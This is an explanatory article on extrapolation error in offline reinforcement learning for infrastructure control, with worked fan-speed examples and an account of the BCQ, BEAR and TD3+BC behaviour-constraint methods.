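# Extrapolation error and pessimism in offline reinforcement learning for infrastructure control

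## Learning a controller from operating logs

Offline reinforcement learning trains a controller from recorded operating data alone. A program learns a rule for running a plant from a fixed record of its past operation, and sends the plant no commands until training is over. Older papers use the name "batch reinforcement learning". Much of the method's appeal lies in infrastructure such as data-centre cooling, office buildings, power stations, electricity grids and communication networks. Sensors there have recorded data for years, and the operators have good reasons not to let an untrained program experiment.

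A controller trained this way tends to overvalue commands that never appear in the logs. The standard remedy is *pessimism*, which means choosing commands using deliberately low estimates of their value where data are sparse. Both the problem and the remedy follow from a single equation, which requires a few definitions.

### States, actions, rewards and values

Reinforcement learning treats control as a sequence of steps. At each step, the controller reads the *state*, the readings that describe the plant at that moment, and gives a command, called the *action*. The plant then moves to a new state, and the controller receives a *reward*, a number that scores how well the step went. In an example from *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025), the state of a chemical process is a temperature and a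 concentration, and the actions set the flow of coolant or reactant.

Real installations are larger. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes server rooms whose state consists of about 80 numbers, read every two to five minutes. These are the temperatures and humidity in the aisles between the racks, the air and water temperatures at each cooling unit, and the power the servers draw. In a room with 11 cooling units, each action consists of 22 numbers, a fan speed and a valve opening for each unit.

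An engineer writes the reward as a formula. Zhan and colleagues start from a constant and subtract the cube of each fan speed (fan power grows with the cube of speed), a term for the valve openings, and penalties that increase as air temperatures pass their limits. Goldfeder, Dean and colleagues (2024), in *The Smart Buildings Control Suite*, score comfort, energy cost and carbon, and leave the weights to the building's operator. Qin, Gao and colleagues (2021) note in *NeoRL*, a set of test tasks meant to resemble industrial practice, that historical records from real plants usually do not include a reward, so someone computes it afterwards from the recorded states.

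A *policy* is a rule that turns a state into an action, and here it is usually a neural network. The *logs* are the fixed record of states, actions, rewards and next states that the program trains on. The *behaviour policy* is whatever produced the logs, which may be an older controller, human operators, or a mixture of the two.

A cooler that saves power now may leave the room too warm an hour later, so a good policy must account for later rewards as well as the next one. The *discount factor*, written γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% as much as an immediate one, and a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The *Q-value* of an action in a given state is the estimated total of these discounted rewards if the controller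 takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. If that policy is the best one possible, the total is the optimal Q-value. A controller that knew the optimal Q-values would only need to take the action with the highest one in each state.

### The Bellman update

One log entry covers one step, whereas a Q-value concerns all the steps to come. The way round this is a recursion named after the mathematician Richard Bellman. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial on the field, derive the usual training rule from it:

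Q(s, a) ← r + γ × max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

Here s is the state in the log entry, a the action that followed, r the reward and s′ the next state. "Max" is the largest current Q-value among the actions a′ open to the controller in s′. The arrow means that the program replaces the number on the left with the number on the right. A neural network has no separate cell for each state and action, so the program instead adjusts the weights to move the left side partway towards the right.

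The log entry contains s, a, r and s′ but not the Q-values at s′, so the program uses its own current estimates of them. Training one value estimate towards a target that includes another is called *bootstrapping*. In a common variant, the actor-critic method, a separate policy network proposes an action a′, and the program uses the Q-value of a′ instead of the maximum.

### Why operators would rather train from logs

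Ordinary reinforcement learning works by trial and error, so the controller performs badly at first. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that in industrial control, trial and error could damage expensive infrastructure. In *A Reinforcement Learning-based Volt-VAR Control Dataset and Testing Environment*, Gao and Yu (2022) trained two standard learning programs for only 100 steps on logs, then put them in charge of simulated feeders, the lines that carry power from a substation to its customers. The programs acted every half hour and needed about 500 steps, or more than ten days of operation, before they did better than the feeders' ordinary control rules. In the meantime, they caused large voltage violations. Some violations continued long after that because the reward also favoured lower line losses, which conflicts with holding the voltage steady.

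Training a controller on a simulated feeder does no harm, but few people would allow it on a real one. Su, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems*, report that training in real environments is rare and happens mainly in low-risk settings such as building energy management. Zhan and colleagues report that commercial data centres tolerate no safety violations.

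The program can instead learn by trial and error in a simulator, which is sensible where a good one exists, but often none does. Gao and Yu write that most electric utilities lack accurate figures for even basic quantities such as the impedance of their own lines. Zhan and colleagues write that simulations of airflow and heat in server rooms take laborious calibration and still leave a large gap to the real room. Such errors matter because, as Su and colleagues warn, a policy can learn actions that are safe only in the simulator.

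For buildings, the difficulty of making a simulator is a weaker reason to learn from logs than it used to be. Liu, Fu and colleagues (2022) wrote in *B2RL* that calibrating a model of a large building takes much time and expertise. Goldfeder and colleagues have since built a deliberately simple simulator, which one technician configured in under three hours for a two-storey building with 173 devices. They still calibrate it against the building's recorded data. Simulators that are easy to set up change how the logs are used, but the logs remain the only evidence of how the particular plant behaves.

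### What the logs contain

Gao and Yu's dataset for Volt-VAR control is a convenient example because anyone can inspect it. Volt-VAR control keeps voltages along a feeder within limits by moving transformer taps and switching capacitor banks in and out. The dataset has logs for three standard test feeders with 13, 123 and 8,500 buses (connection points). Its household demand data derive from half-hourly readings of real London smart meters and cover 27,649 time steps. The rest of the data were computed, using a power-flow program to calculate the voltages and conventional fixed rules to set the devices.

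On the smallest feeder the rule for a capacitor is to switch it on below 118 volts, switch it off above 122 and otherwise leave it alone. Such a rule gives the same command whenever the same conditions come round. The logs therefore have no example of a capacitor left on at 124 volts, and nobody can read off from them what would have followed. The largest feeder has a purer case. Its capacitor 3 stays disconnected at every one of the 27,649 steps, yet a learned controller is free to connect it. Connecting it is an *untried action*, one that the logs do not contain in states like the present one. (The literature says "out-of-distribution action".)

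*Coverage* is how much of the relevant range of states and actions the logs contain, and on a feeder of this size it is bound to be poor. Twelve tap changers with 33 positions each and ten capacitors allow more than 10²¹ combined settings, of which the logs can hold at most 27,649. This comparison is a little unfair, because no engineer would want most of those combinations, and Gao and Yu's Q-network adds up a separate value for each device instead of learning one for every combination. But this method still has no data on capacitor 3's other setting, which has never been used.

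Logs from working plants also tend to cover a narrow range of actions, because they record routine operation. In the data that Goldfeder and colleagues collected over six years from 11 North American buildings, the actions follow each building's existing baseline policy, and technicians typically program fixed operating conditions into such equipment. Liu and colleagues published a year of records from 15 rooms of a university building, taken from its ordinary management system. In most data centres, each cooling unit still has its own local controller, which operators tune by hand and set cautiously to prevent overheating. Zhan and colleagues call the resulting coverage quite narrow. Coverage is similar where people give the commands because, according to Qin and colleagues, operators stick to knowledge passed down from one generation to the next.

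Years of data can also contain less to learn from than their length suggests. The 2022 conference version of *NeoRL* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues) gives the example of an urban power network that responds every five minutes. A year of its records, split into weeks, yields about 52 training sequences, all generated under a nearly deterministic policy. The successor benchmark *NeoRL-2* (Gao, Tu and colleagues, 2025), written after several more years of applied work, describes data from deployed control systems as "extremely conservative".

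Emergencies are scarce in the logs because the incumbent controller exists to prevent them. This is an inference from how people run such plants rather than a count, but it is a strong one. A server room under cautious control stays at normal temperatures for years, so its logs contain little information about abnormal ones. The Volt-VAR data have the same gap by construction. Their variation comes from household demand, and Gao and Yu list no line faults or outages among the inputs.

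Researchers have mostly tested their methods on data unlike plant logs. *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) introduced a widely used set of offline benchmark tasks, mostly simulated robots, in which a typical dataset has a million steps. The walking robots have one dataset from a policy with random weights, one from a half-trained policy, one with everything a policy did on its way to being half-trained, and one that mixes expert and inferior behaviour in equal parts. The data therefore includes both good and bad actions in similar states, which a plant log lacks. D4RL also comes with simulators, so anyone can test a finished policy by running it.

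Fu and colleagues warned that narrow data from hand-written controllers can make training diverge, and they included some narrow datasets in D4RL, among them 25 human demonstrations for each task of a robotic hand. Qin and colleagues went further by collecting data with policies that add random variation on only a fifth of the steps, and on none in the task that imitates industrial plant. In the 2021 version of their work, simply copying the logged actions beat the offline learning methods in nearly half the tasks. A good score on the varied parts of D4RL is therefore weak evidence of how well a method will perform with a real plant's logs.

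Narrow logs also limit what any method can gain. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* observes that if the logs already contain the best way to run the plant, the controller need only copy it. Otherwise, an improved policy has to depart from the behaviour policy somewhere, and it will then reach states that the behaviour policy visited less often or not at all. Levine and colleagues note that no algorithm can help if the logs never reach the high-reward states, so they assume from then on that coverage is adequate. That assumption is harder to justify for an operator with one incumbent controller and no permission to experiment.

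### A server room with one cooler

This example uses an invented server room so that readers can check the arithmetic by hand. The room has one cooler, whose fan can run at 40, 60, 70 or 80% of full speed. At normal temperatures, the existing controller has used 60, 70 and 80%, but never 40%.

The best setting is 70%, which earns a reward of 1 per step. At 60% the room runs slightly warm and the reward is 0; at 80% the fan wastes electricity and the reward is −1. At 40% the servers would overheat, for a reward of −7, but no entry in the logs shows this. The low speed could even look attractive, because by the cube law a fan at 40% draws less than a fifth of the power it draws at 70%.

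The discount factor is 0.9. For simplicity, the state does not change: the room is back at normal temperature at the next step whatever the fan does, and the −7 is the whole penalty for the overheating.

Let V be the largest of the four optimal Q-values. Because s′ is the same state as s, V is also the maximum in the Bellman update, so each action's optimal Q-value equals its reward plus 0.9V. The largest Q-value therefore belongs to the action with the largest reward, which is the 70% action with a reward of 1. This gives V = 1 + 0.9V, so V = 10. Each of the other three Q-values is the action's reward plus 0.9 × 10 = 9.

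| Fan speed | In the logs? | Reward per step | Optimal Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | yes | 0 | 0 + 9 = 9 |
| 70% | yes | 1 | 1 + 9 = 10 |
| 80% | yes | −1 | −1 + 9 = 8 |
| 40% | never | −7 | −7 + 9 = 2 |

Running at 40% overheats the servers but still has a positive value, 2, because that value assumes the controller switches to 70% after one step and stays there. A controller that stayed at 40% would collect −7 at every step, or −70 in all. Only the ranking matters for choosing an action, and 40% comes last by a wide margin.

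A program given all four rewards would reach the same numbers by repeating the update. If every value starts at zero, the first pass gives 0, 1, −1 and −7, in the order of the table. The second adds 0.9 times the new maximum, which is 1, to each reward and gives 0.9, 1.9, −0.1 and −6.1. Each pass closes a tenth of the remaining gap, and after 50 passes every value is within about 0.05 of its final one. But the logs contain only three of the four rewards, while the update takes the maximum over all four speeds.

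## Extrapolation error: why untried actions look better than they are

The program needs a Q-value for the 40% fan speed to take that maximum, but it has no log entry to compute one from. The network still outputs a Q-value for 40%, because it calculates every Q-value from the same weights. Training fits those weights to the speeds in the logs, so the Q-value for 40% is a by-product of the fit. *Extrapolation error* is the error in a Q-value for a state and action that the logs do not support. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) named this error in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* and showed that it can ruin a controller trained from logs alone.

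The log supports some actions better than others. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that a network also fits rare log entries badly, because training weights each action by how often it occurs. If the plant behaves partly at random, a few entries may also misrepresent what usually follows an action. Untried actions are the extreme case of poor support and the simplest to understand.

### How one wrong guess spreads

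Suppose training has already brought the three logged speeds to their optimal values: 9 for 60%, 10 for 70% and 8 for 80%. These values do not determine the value at 40%. The best-fitting straight line gives 10.5 there, which is higher than the value of the best logged action. A parabola through all three points gives −2. One cubic through the same points gives 13, and other cubics can give any value. The optimal value is 2. A neural network fits a more complicated curve, but the logs constrain it no better at 40%.

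Say the network's guess is 13. The update takes the maximum of 9, 10, 8 and 13, so it uses the guess. If the guess had been −2, also wrong, the maximum would have been 10 and the error would have had no effect. Extrapolation errors need not be positive on average, as Fujimoto and colleagues note, but taking the maximum biases the update upwards because it drops low guesses and keeps high ones.

The more untried actions there are, the more likely it is that the program overestimates the value of at least one. If each estimate is independent and as likely to be too high as too low, the chance that ten of them are all too low is 1 in 1,024. Real controllers choose among far more than ten actions. In an actor-critic program, the policy network gradually shifts towards whatever action has the highest Q-value, which amounts to a search for the critic's largest overestimates.

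Bootstrapping then carries the error into the values of the logged actions. The target for 70% should be 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, but the guess of 13 raises it to 1 + 0.9 × 13 = 12.7.

| Fan speed | Optimal Q-value | Value with a guess of 13 for 40% | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 9 | 0 + 11.7 = 11.7 | +2.7 |
| 70% | 10 | 1 + 11.7 = 12.7 | +2.7 |
| 80% | 8 | −1 + 11.7 = 10.7 | +2.7 |
| 40% | 2 | 13 (the guess) | +11 |

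The logged rewards are correct, the program has used them correctly, and the three logged speeds are still in the right order. But 40% now ranks first, so the finished controller runs the fan at 40% at every step. Its total reward is −70, compared with an estimated Q-value of 13.

If the guess for 40% stayed at 13, the error would grow no further. In a network it rarely does, because the weights that raise the value of 70% usually raise the values of nearby actions too. Suppose the guess for 40% is always 3 above the value for 70%. The value for 70% then climbs from 10 to 37 before it settles. If the guess is instead always 30% above, each pass multiplies the value by 0.9 × 1.3 = 1.17 and adds 1, and after 50 passes it is above 40,000 and still growing. Gulcehre, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2021) call this a vicious loop in *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* and prove that ordinary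 gradient training can send the values to infinity.

A controller can fail even when its values for the logged actions are correct. Fujimoto and colleagues constructed a plant with two states, A and B, and two actions, here called "run" and "rest". Running in A earns 1, and nothing else earns anything. The logs contain only the best policy, which runs in A and rests in B. An older learning method, which uses no neural network, values an action by averaging the log entries for the same action in nearby states. Each action has just one entry here, so the method gives it the same value in both states. With γ = 0.9, that value is 5.26 for running and 4.74 for resting. Both values are correct for the logged cases. In B, however, the controller wrongly chooses to run because running has the higher value, even though the logs never contain that action in B.

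### How large the error can grow

Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, analysed the copying step and called the result "bootstrapping error". Write ζ (zeta) for the total error in a Q-value, meaning its distance from the optimal one, and δ (delta) for the fresh error, meaning the distance between the network's output and its own training target. After pass k,

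ζₖ(s, a) ≤ δₖ(s, a) + γ × max over a′ of ζₖ₋₁(s′, a′)

If the next state is partly random, the last term is an average over the possible next states. Training reduces δ only for the states and actions in the logs. For all others δ can be large, and the last term carries it back to earlier states, discounted once per step. In the server room, the logged speeds have a fresh error of zero, and the formula limits their total error to 0.9 × 11 = 9.9. The actual error is 0.9 × (13 − 10) = 2.7, because the guess of 13 for 40% replaces a correct maximum of 10. The limit is higher because it uses the difference between 13 and 2, the correct value for 40%.

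Kumar and colleagues also bounded the loss in performance, meaning how far the finished policy falls short of the best one. Their bound covers a program that takes its maximum over some chosen set of policies:

loss ≤ γ/(1 − γ)² × [C × D + α × (1 − γ)/γ]

D is the fresh error at the worst action the set allows, averaged over the logged states. C compares how often policies in the set would visit each state with how often that state appears in the logs. It equals 1 if the set contains only the behaviour policy, and it can be infinite if the set contains policies that reach states outside the logs. The last quantity, α, measures how much the program loses if the set excludes the best policy.

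An ordinary Bellman update excludes no policies, so α is zero and the bound depends only on C and D, apart from the discount factor. The server room has a single state, so C is 1. The new error at 40% is the gap between the guess of 13 and the target that a log entry would have supplied, −7 + 0.9 × 13 = 4.7, so D is 8.3. The bound is therefore 90 × 8.3 = 747, while the true loss is 80, from +10 to −70. Although the bound is loose, it shows where the problem lies, because fitting the three logged speeds more closely leaves the 8.3 unchanged. Restricting the update to a smaller set of policies would remove this error but increase α, and behaviour constraints are based on that trade-off. The multiplier in the bound rises from 90 when γ = 0.9 to 9,900 when γ = 0.99.

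### Why trial and error corrects it

An online program, which operates the plant while it learns, can make the same wrong guess but will recover from it. The program tries 40% because it has the highest Q-value. The room overheats for one step, the log gains an entry with a reward of −7, and the target for 40% becomes 4.7. The highest Q-value is now 12.7, for 70%. The next update lowers it to 1 + 0.9 × 12.7 = 12.43, and further passes return it to 10.

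Overestimation can even be useful in online learning. Fujimoto and colleagues compare it to "optimism in the face of uncertainty", a strategy in which a program tries the actions it has the least data on and so collects the missing data. Standard reinforcement learning programs were developed for online learning, and collecting new data is their only safeguard against overestimates.

Offline, the program never tries 40%, so it never gets an entry with −7. Longer training reuses the same entries and spreads the error further. The guess gets its first real test when the operator puts the finished controller in charge of the room.

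### Errors that look similar

Noise, a more familiar cause, also makes Q-learning overestimate values. Suppose two logged actions are both worth exactly 10, and each estimate is independently off by 1, up or down with equal chance. The larger estimate is 11 three times out of four and 9 otherwise, so it averages 10.5. This bias shrinks as the log gains more entries for those actions. Double DQN, a well-known remedy, chooses the action with one network and takes its value from another.

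Gulcehre and colleagues checked whether that remedy is enough offline. They trained Double DQN on logs of Atari video games, ran the resulting policies in the games for 100 episodes, and compared the predicted values with the rewards that actually followed. Double DQN still overestimated severely, and the problem grew as they cut the dataset down. They concluded that extrapolation was the main source. This is an argument by elimination, since nobody measured the two errors separately, but a second result points the same way. When they took the maximum out of training altogether and simply estimated the value of the behaviour policy, most of the overestimation disappeared. (That change removes the bias from noise too, so it could not settle the matter alone.)

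Overfitting, in which a network memorises a small dataset and does badly on anything else, does not seem to explain the error. Kumar and colleagues trained soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard online reinforcement learning algorithm, on expert data from HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. SAC's score improved at first and then collapsed to below zero, while its Q-values became enormous. More data usually reduces overfitting, but larger datasets did not prevent the collapse. The extra data came from the same expert, so it presumably contained more examples of the same actions and few of any others, though more data does help when it contains different actions.

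Hidden causes in the logs are a separate problem, and possibly a serious one for plants with human operators. Suppose the operators of the server room chose 60% only on nights when someone had propped open a door to a cold loading bay, and no sensor recorded the door. The entries for 60% might then show a reward of 2 instead of 0. The program would value that speed at 2 + 0.9 × 2 + … = 20 and choose it every night, though the reward is 0 when the door is shut. More entries of the same kind would only make the wrong estimate more precise. A method that lowers the estimated value of untried actions would not correct the error either, because this action is in the logs, perhaps thousands of times. To correct it, the operators have to record whether the door is open or test 60% with the door shut.

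### The founding experiments

Fujimoto and colleagues established the problem in experiments with simulated robots. They worked mainly with Hopper, a single leg that has to hop forwards, and with DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), an actor-critic algorithm. In each test, one copy of DDPG controlled the robot and produced the data. A second copy, with different random starting weights, learned from that data and acted only when the researchers measured its score. They tested three kinds of data buffer and repeated each test five times.

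The *final buffer* held everything the first copy did during a million steps of training, with strong random noise added to its actions to vary the data. The second copy then trained on the complete buffer. Despite the variety, the second copy's value estimates were highly unstable, and it performed much worse than the policy that had collected the data.

For the *imitation* buffer, the researchers trained 15 copies, took the best five as experts, and recorded a million steps from each. A program that only copied these actions would have done well, but DDPG quickly moved away from them towards actions it overvalued. Its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn the task.

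In the *concurrent* test, the most revealing one, both copies trained side by side on the same growing buffer with the same algorithm. They differed only in their starting weights and in which of them controlled the robot. The active copy learned normally, with stable values, while the passive copy did markedly worse in every trial, so neither the data nor the algorithm was inadequate in itself. Only the active copy's mistakes entered the buffer, where training could correct them. The shared data also matched the active copy's current policy more closely, and the experiment does not separate these two advantages.

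On two much easier tasks, swinging up a pendulum and reaching with a two-jointed arm, however, Fujimoto and colleagues found that DDPG learned successfully from only 5,000 steps of random actions. Kumar and colleagues compared random and near-optimal data on harder robot tasks, with a million steps per dataset, using TD3, a later relative of DDPG. TD3 often did well on data from a random policy and failed on data from a near-optimal one. Their explanation is that a random policy tries every action with equal probability, leaving none untried, whereas an expert's data contains no examples of mistakes.

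They showed how the error spreads in a small grid world. The goal was in the bottom-left corner, but the behaviour policy nearly always led to the bottom-right, with a little random exploration. Ordinary updates spread large errors from the rarely visited squares to the well-visited ones, where the data alone would have given good values.

The more consistently a plant's existing controller takes the right action, the less suitable its logs are for training a program that doesn't correct for extrapolation error.

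The problem also affects controllers that choose from a short list of actions, not only robots with continuous movements. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) reported tests on several Atari games, using data produced by a single policy. The existing algorithms did worse than both that policy and an ordinary Q-learning program that could play the games as it learned. The algorithms with the best scores also had stable value estimates. This correlation is consistent with extrapolation error as the explanation but does not prove it.

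Gulcehre and colleagues later varied coverage directly, in a three-dimensional maze game. One dataset came from an expert program, and the other came from the same program with a quarter of its actions replaced by random ones. On the expert data, plain copying beat every offline learning method they tried. With the random actions mixed in, copying did considerably worse, while an uncorrected Q-learning program improved even though it was learning from worse play.

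### A test on heating and cooling

*Experimental evaluation of offline reinforcement learning for HVAC control in buildings* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies these questions for heating, ventilation and air conditioning in two simulated buildings. The first, simulated with Greek weather, has flats and offices in 13 thermal zones, and its controller chooses five numbers that set temperatures and air flows. The second is a data centre with two zones, and its controller chooses four numbers. For the data centre, the researchers trained controllers on weather from four American locations and tested them on weather from Hong Kong.

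They first compared two datasets of 3 million steps each. One was a final buffer in Fujimoto's sense, the complete training history of a SAC controller with some noise on every action. The other came from a trained SAC controller with noise on only 10% of its steps, so it had better operation but narrower coverage. They used each dataset to train SAC and TD3, which do not correct for extrapolation error, and three offline methods that do.

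All five methods eventually performed well on the varied data, though the corrected ones learned faster. On the narrow data, SAC and TD3 did far worse, while the corrected methods still performed well. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which lowers the values of untried actions, was the best of the corrected methods in most cases. So noise on a tenth of the steps was not enough to protect an uncorrected method, even in a simulator with four or five control numbers.

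SAC and TD3 succeeded on the varied data, while DDPG failed on Hopper's final buffer. Wang and colleagues had three times as many steps as Fujimoto and colleagues, and used a discount factor of 0.9 rather than 0.99. In the server-room arithmetic, values grow without limit if a guess stays 11% above the best logged value at γ = 0.9, but only 1% above is enough at γ = 0.99. The discount factor may therefore help explain the different results, though neither group tested this, and the programs and tasks also differed. This explanation suggests that plants with slow, long-delayed effects are more exposed to extrapolation error.

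Wang and colleagues then varied the quality of the data. They scored each stretch of operation by how far its reward fell short of a well-trained controller's, as a fraction of that controller's reward, and lowered the quality by adding noise to the expert's commands on a chosen share of steps. On each dataset they trained a CQL controller. The purest data did not generally give the best controller:

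| Building | Size of the noise (standard deviation) | Share of noisy steps that gave the best controller |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre | 0.1 | 20% |
| Data centre | 0.2 | 10% |
| Data centre | 0.3 | 5%, the lowest share tested |
| Flats and offices | 0.1 to 0.3 | 30% to 50% |

So coverage still matters after a correction for extrapolation error. The right amount of noise differed between the two buildings. Wang and colleagues found it by running every stage of each controller in the simulator and keeping the best result, which an operator could not have done.

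Dataset size mattered less. Cutting the dataset from a million steps to 100,000 had no evident effect on control, whereas SAC had needed about a million steps to learn by trial and error. At six commands an hour, 100,000 steps is just under two years of data-centre operation, and many sites have records covering that long. But these datasets included deliberate noise on 20% of the steps for the data centre and 50% for the other building. Two years of records from a fixed rule would contain far fewer different actions.

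The study's headline gains also need care, because they come from controllers that learned by trial and error in the simulator. Wang and colleagues report only that CQL controllers trained on those controllers' data gave similar results. In the flats and offices, the trial-and-error controllers cut power use by 12.1% against a rule-based controller and reduced the share of temperatures outside the comfort range from 35% to 28%. In the data centre, they reduced that share from 30.9% to 2.4% but used about 5% more power.

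The same comparison clearly shows the effect of missing information. Given only the current readings, the trial-and-error controller for the flats and offices left temperatures out of range 46% of the time and used more power than the rule-based controller. The better figures came after the researchers also gave it the last 20 sets of readings. Extrapolation error was probably not the cause, since this controller could try its actions and see what followed. A history of readings can supply some of what a single reading leaves out, such as whether a room is warming or cooling. It cannot reveal an operator's reasons for a command if those reasons did not affect any sensor reading. This study did not have that problem, because trained programs had produced all the logs, not human operators or a building's existing rules.

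## Behaviour constraints: keeping the controller near logged actions

The error in the server room arose because the maximum was taken over four fan speeds, including 40%, which was not in the logs. Taking the maximum over only the three logged speeds fixes this. The maximum is then 10, the value of 70%, whatever the network outputs for 40%, and the values of the logged speeds stay correct. This restriction is an example of a *behaviour constraint*, a term or rule that keeps the learned policy close to the actions in the logs.

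Fujimoto and colleagues proved that the restricted maximum works when the plant has a finite number of states and actions, each action in a given state always has the same result, and the logs consist of unbroken stretches of operation. Under these conditions, the program finds the best policy that uses only logged actions, and from any logged state that policy does at least as well as the behaviour policy. Real readings are continuous, so exactly the same state hardly ever recurs. The program has to use similar states to decide which actions count as logged, and the methods in this family differ mainly in how they do this.

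### Action frequencies and the logged set

Suppose the operators in the server-room example ran the fan at 60% for half of the steps, at 80% for 48%, and at 70%, the best speed, for the remaining 2%. Their average reward was −0.46 per step, for a discounted total of −4.6. A controller that always runs the fan at 70% earns a discounted total of 10.

Some constraints require the controller to choose each action about as often as the operators did in the logs. The mismatch is usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a controller that always takes the same action, this equals the natural logarithm of 1/p, where p is that action's share of the logs. Always running at 60%, which makes up half the logs, gives ln 2 = 0.69. Always running at 70%, which makes up 2%, gives ln 50 = 3.9. A limit of 1 therefore allows the first controller and forbids the second, even though 70% is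 the better speed, only because the operators seldom chose it.

A *support constraint* requires only that the action appears in the logs. In Kumar and colleagues' definition, the policy may take an action with any frequency, provided the behaviour policy takes it in that state with probability at least ε (epsilon). With ε at 1%, the controller can always run at 70% and earn 10, but 40% is still excluded. With ε at 5%, 70% is excluded too, and the best remaining controller runs at 60% and earns a total of 0.

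A low threshold also has a drawback, because it allows rare actions, which have few log entries. If the logs hold 1,000 steps, only 20 of them record what happens at 70%, and with so few, a poor action can look like the best one by chance.

### BCQ: choosing among imitated actions

Fujimoto and colleagues proposed Batch-Constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ) together with their account of extrapolation error. BCQ trains a generative model, a network that produces random actions resembling the logged ones for a given state. The program draws n candidates a₁, …, aₙ from this model. Another network, ξ (xi), shifts each candidate by at most Φ (phi) towards a higher value, and the controller takes the best result:

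π(s) = the action aᵢ + ξ(s, aᵢ) with the highest Q-value

The same candidates replace the full maximum during training. BCQ has two Q-networks, Q₁ and Q₂, and trains both towards the target

r + γ × max over i of [λ × min(Q₁, Q₂) + (1 − λ) × max(Q₁, Q₂)]

Both networks here take s′ and the shifted candidate as inputs, and λ (lambda) sets the weight of the lower estimate. With λ = 0.75, estimates of 12 and 6 give 7.5, below their average of 9. Their estimates tend to differ where data are scarce, so the formula also adds some pessimism there.

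BCQ copies the logs when it has one candidate and no shift, and becomes ordinary Q-learning when candidates and shifts are unlimited. In the server room, a Φ of 5 percentage points prevents BCQ from choosing 40%, but a Φ of 30 allows it. Having more candidates also makes BCQ more likely to consider rare actions. If 70% makes up 2% of the logged actions, the chance that ten candidates include it is only 18%, but with 100 candidates it is 87%. In practice, BCQ favours common actions, although it has no rule against rare ones.

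BCQ matched or beat the behaviour policy in the tests where DDPG had failed, and its value estimates were stable. Trained on 100,000 steps from an expert that acted at random 30% of the time and with strong noise otherwise, it did much better than that expert. Kumar and colleagues, however, found that BCQ often scored about the same as plain copying on a million steps from a partially trained policy, and that it did poorly on data from a random policy. They concluded that its constraint is too strict.

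### BEAR: an approximate support constraint

Kumar and colleagues designed their own method, BEAR (bootstrapping error accumulation reduction), to constrain support instead of frequency. It trains several Q-networks and looks for the policy with the highest value according to the lowest of them, subject to a limit on the distance between the policy's actions and the logged ones. The distance is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

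MMD² = average k(x, x′) − 2 × average k(x, y) + average k(y, y′)

The x's are actions drawn from the policy and the y's are actions drawn from the logs. The function k measures how similar two actions are. It is 1 when they are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart.

In the server room, a sample of four log entries will usually miss the 70% speed. Suppose it contains 60% twice and 80% twice, and k is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. MMD² is then 0.04 for always running at 70%, 0.20 for always running at 60%, and 1.06 for always running at 40%. As intended, the rare 70% speed scores low and the untried 40% speed scores high. But 70% scores low because it lies between two common speeds, and it would do so even if nobody had ever tried it. A rare but excellent speed of 90% would score 0.60. Kumar and colleagues present MMD as a rough substitute, supported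 by numerical simulations with small samples, and leave a sound method for actions with many dimensions to future work.

BEAR beat BCQ by a wide margin on data from the partially trained policy, and was the only method tested that learned from both random and near-optimal data. Replacing MMD with a KL constraint worsened results on the mediocre data, even after careful tuning. Later comparisons on narrower data were much less favourable to BEAR. On three D4RL tasks with a robot arm in a kitchen, BEAR scored zero and plain copying scored between 38 and 65, according to figures in Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*.

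Neither BCQ nor BEAR limits which states the controller reaches. Suppose heat builds up in the server room and the operators only ever used 60% for a few minutes at a time. A controller that holds 60% for an hour begins with a logged action in a logged state and ends in an *unlogged state*, one outside the range the logs cover. (The literature says "out-of-distribution state".) Kumar and colleagues' theory reflects this gap. With a support constraint, their coefficient C, which compares the states the policy visits with the states in the logs, satisfies

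C ≤ C₀ × [1 + γ × (1 − ε) / ((1 − γ) × f)]

C₀ is the coefficient for the behaviour policy alone, and f is the fraction of the logs in the rarest state that a permitted policy can reach. With C₀ = 1, γ = 0.9, ε = 1% and f = 0.001, the limit is 8,911, which is so high that it constrains very little.

In an unlogged state, BCQ's generative model still proposes candidate actions, but they may not resemble anything an operator would do there. BEAR also samples several actions from its policy at every step of operation. Both methods then pick the action with the highest Q-value, which in a state without data again tends to be an overestimate.

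### TD3+BC: a penalty on distance

BCQ and BEAR need extra networks and several settings. Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, asked how much of this machinery is necessary. They took TD3, the standard online algorithm, and added one term for behaviour cloning (BC), the usual name for plain copying. The policy maximises the average over the logs of

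λ × Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²

The first term rewards a high value and the second penalises the squared distance from the logged action a. To balance them across tasks, Fujimoto and Gu set λ to 2.5 divided by the average absolute Q-value. They also rescaled each sensor's readings to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

The penalty discourages untried actions without forbidding them. In the server room, with speeds from 40% to 80% rescaled to run from −1 to 1, moving the policy from 70% to 40% raises the average penalty by 2.2. The average Q-value in the logs is 8.5, so λ is 0.29. The estimated Q-value of 13 for 40%, which made the unconstrained controller fail, is now too low for the policy to choose that speed, but an estimate above 17.6 would still lead the policy to choose it.

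A squared distance also has the weakness of pulling the policy towards the average logged action. Here the average is 69.8%, which happens to be almost ideal. But if operators run a chiller either at full load or not at all, the average is a part load that they have never tried.

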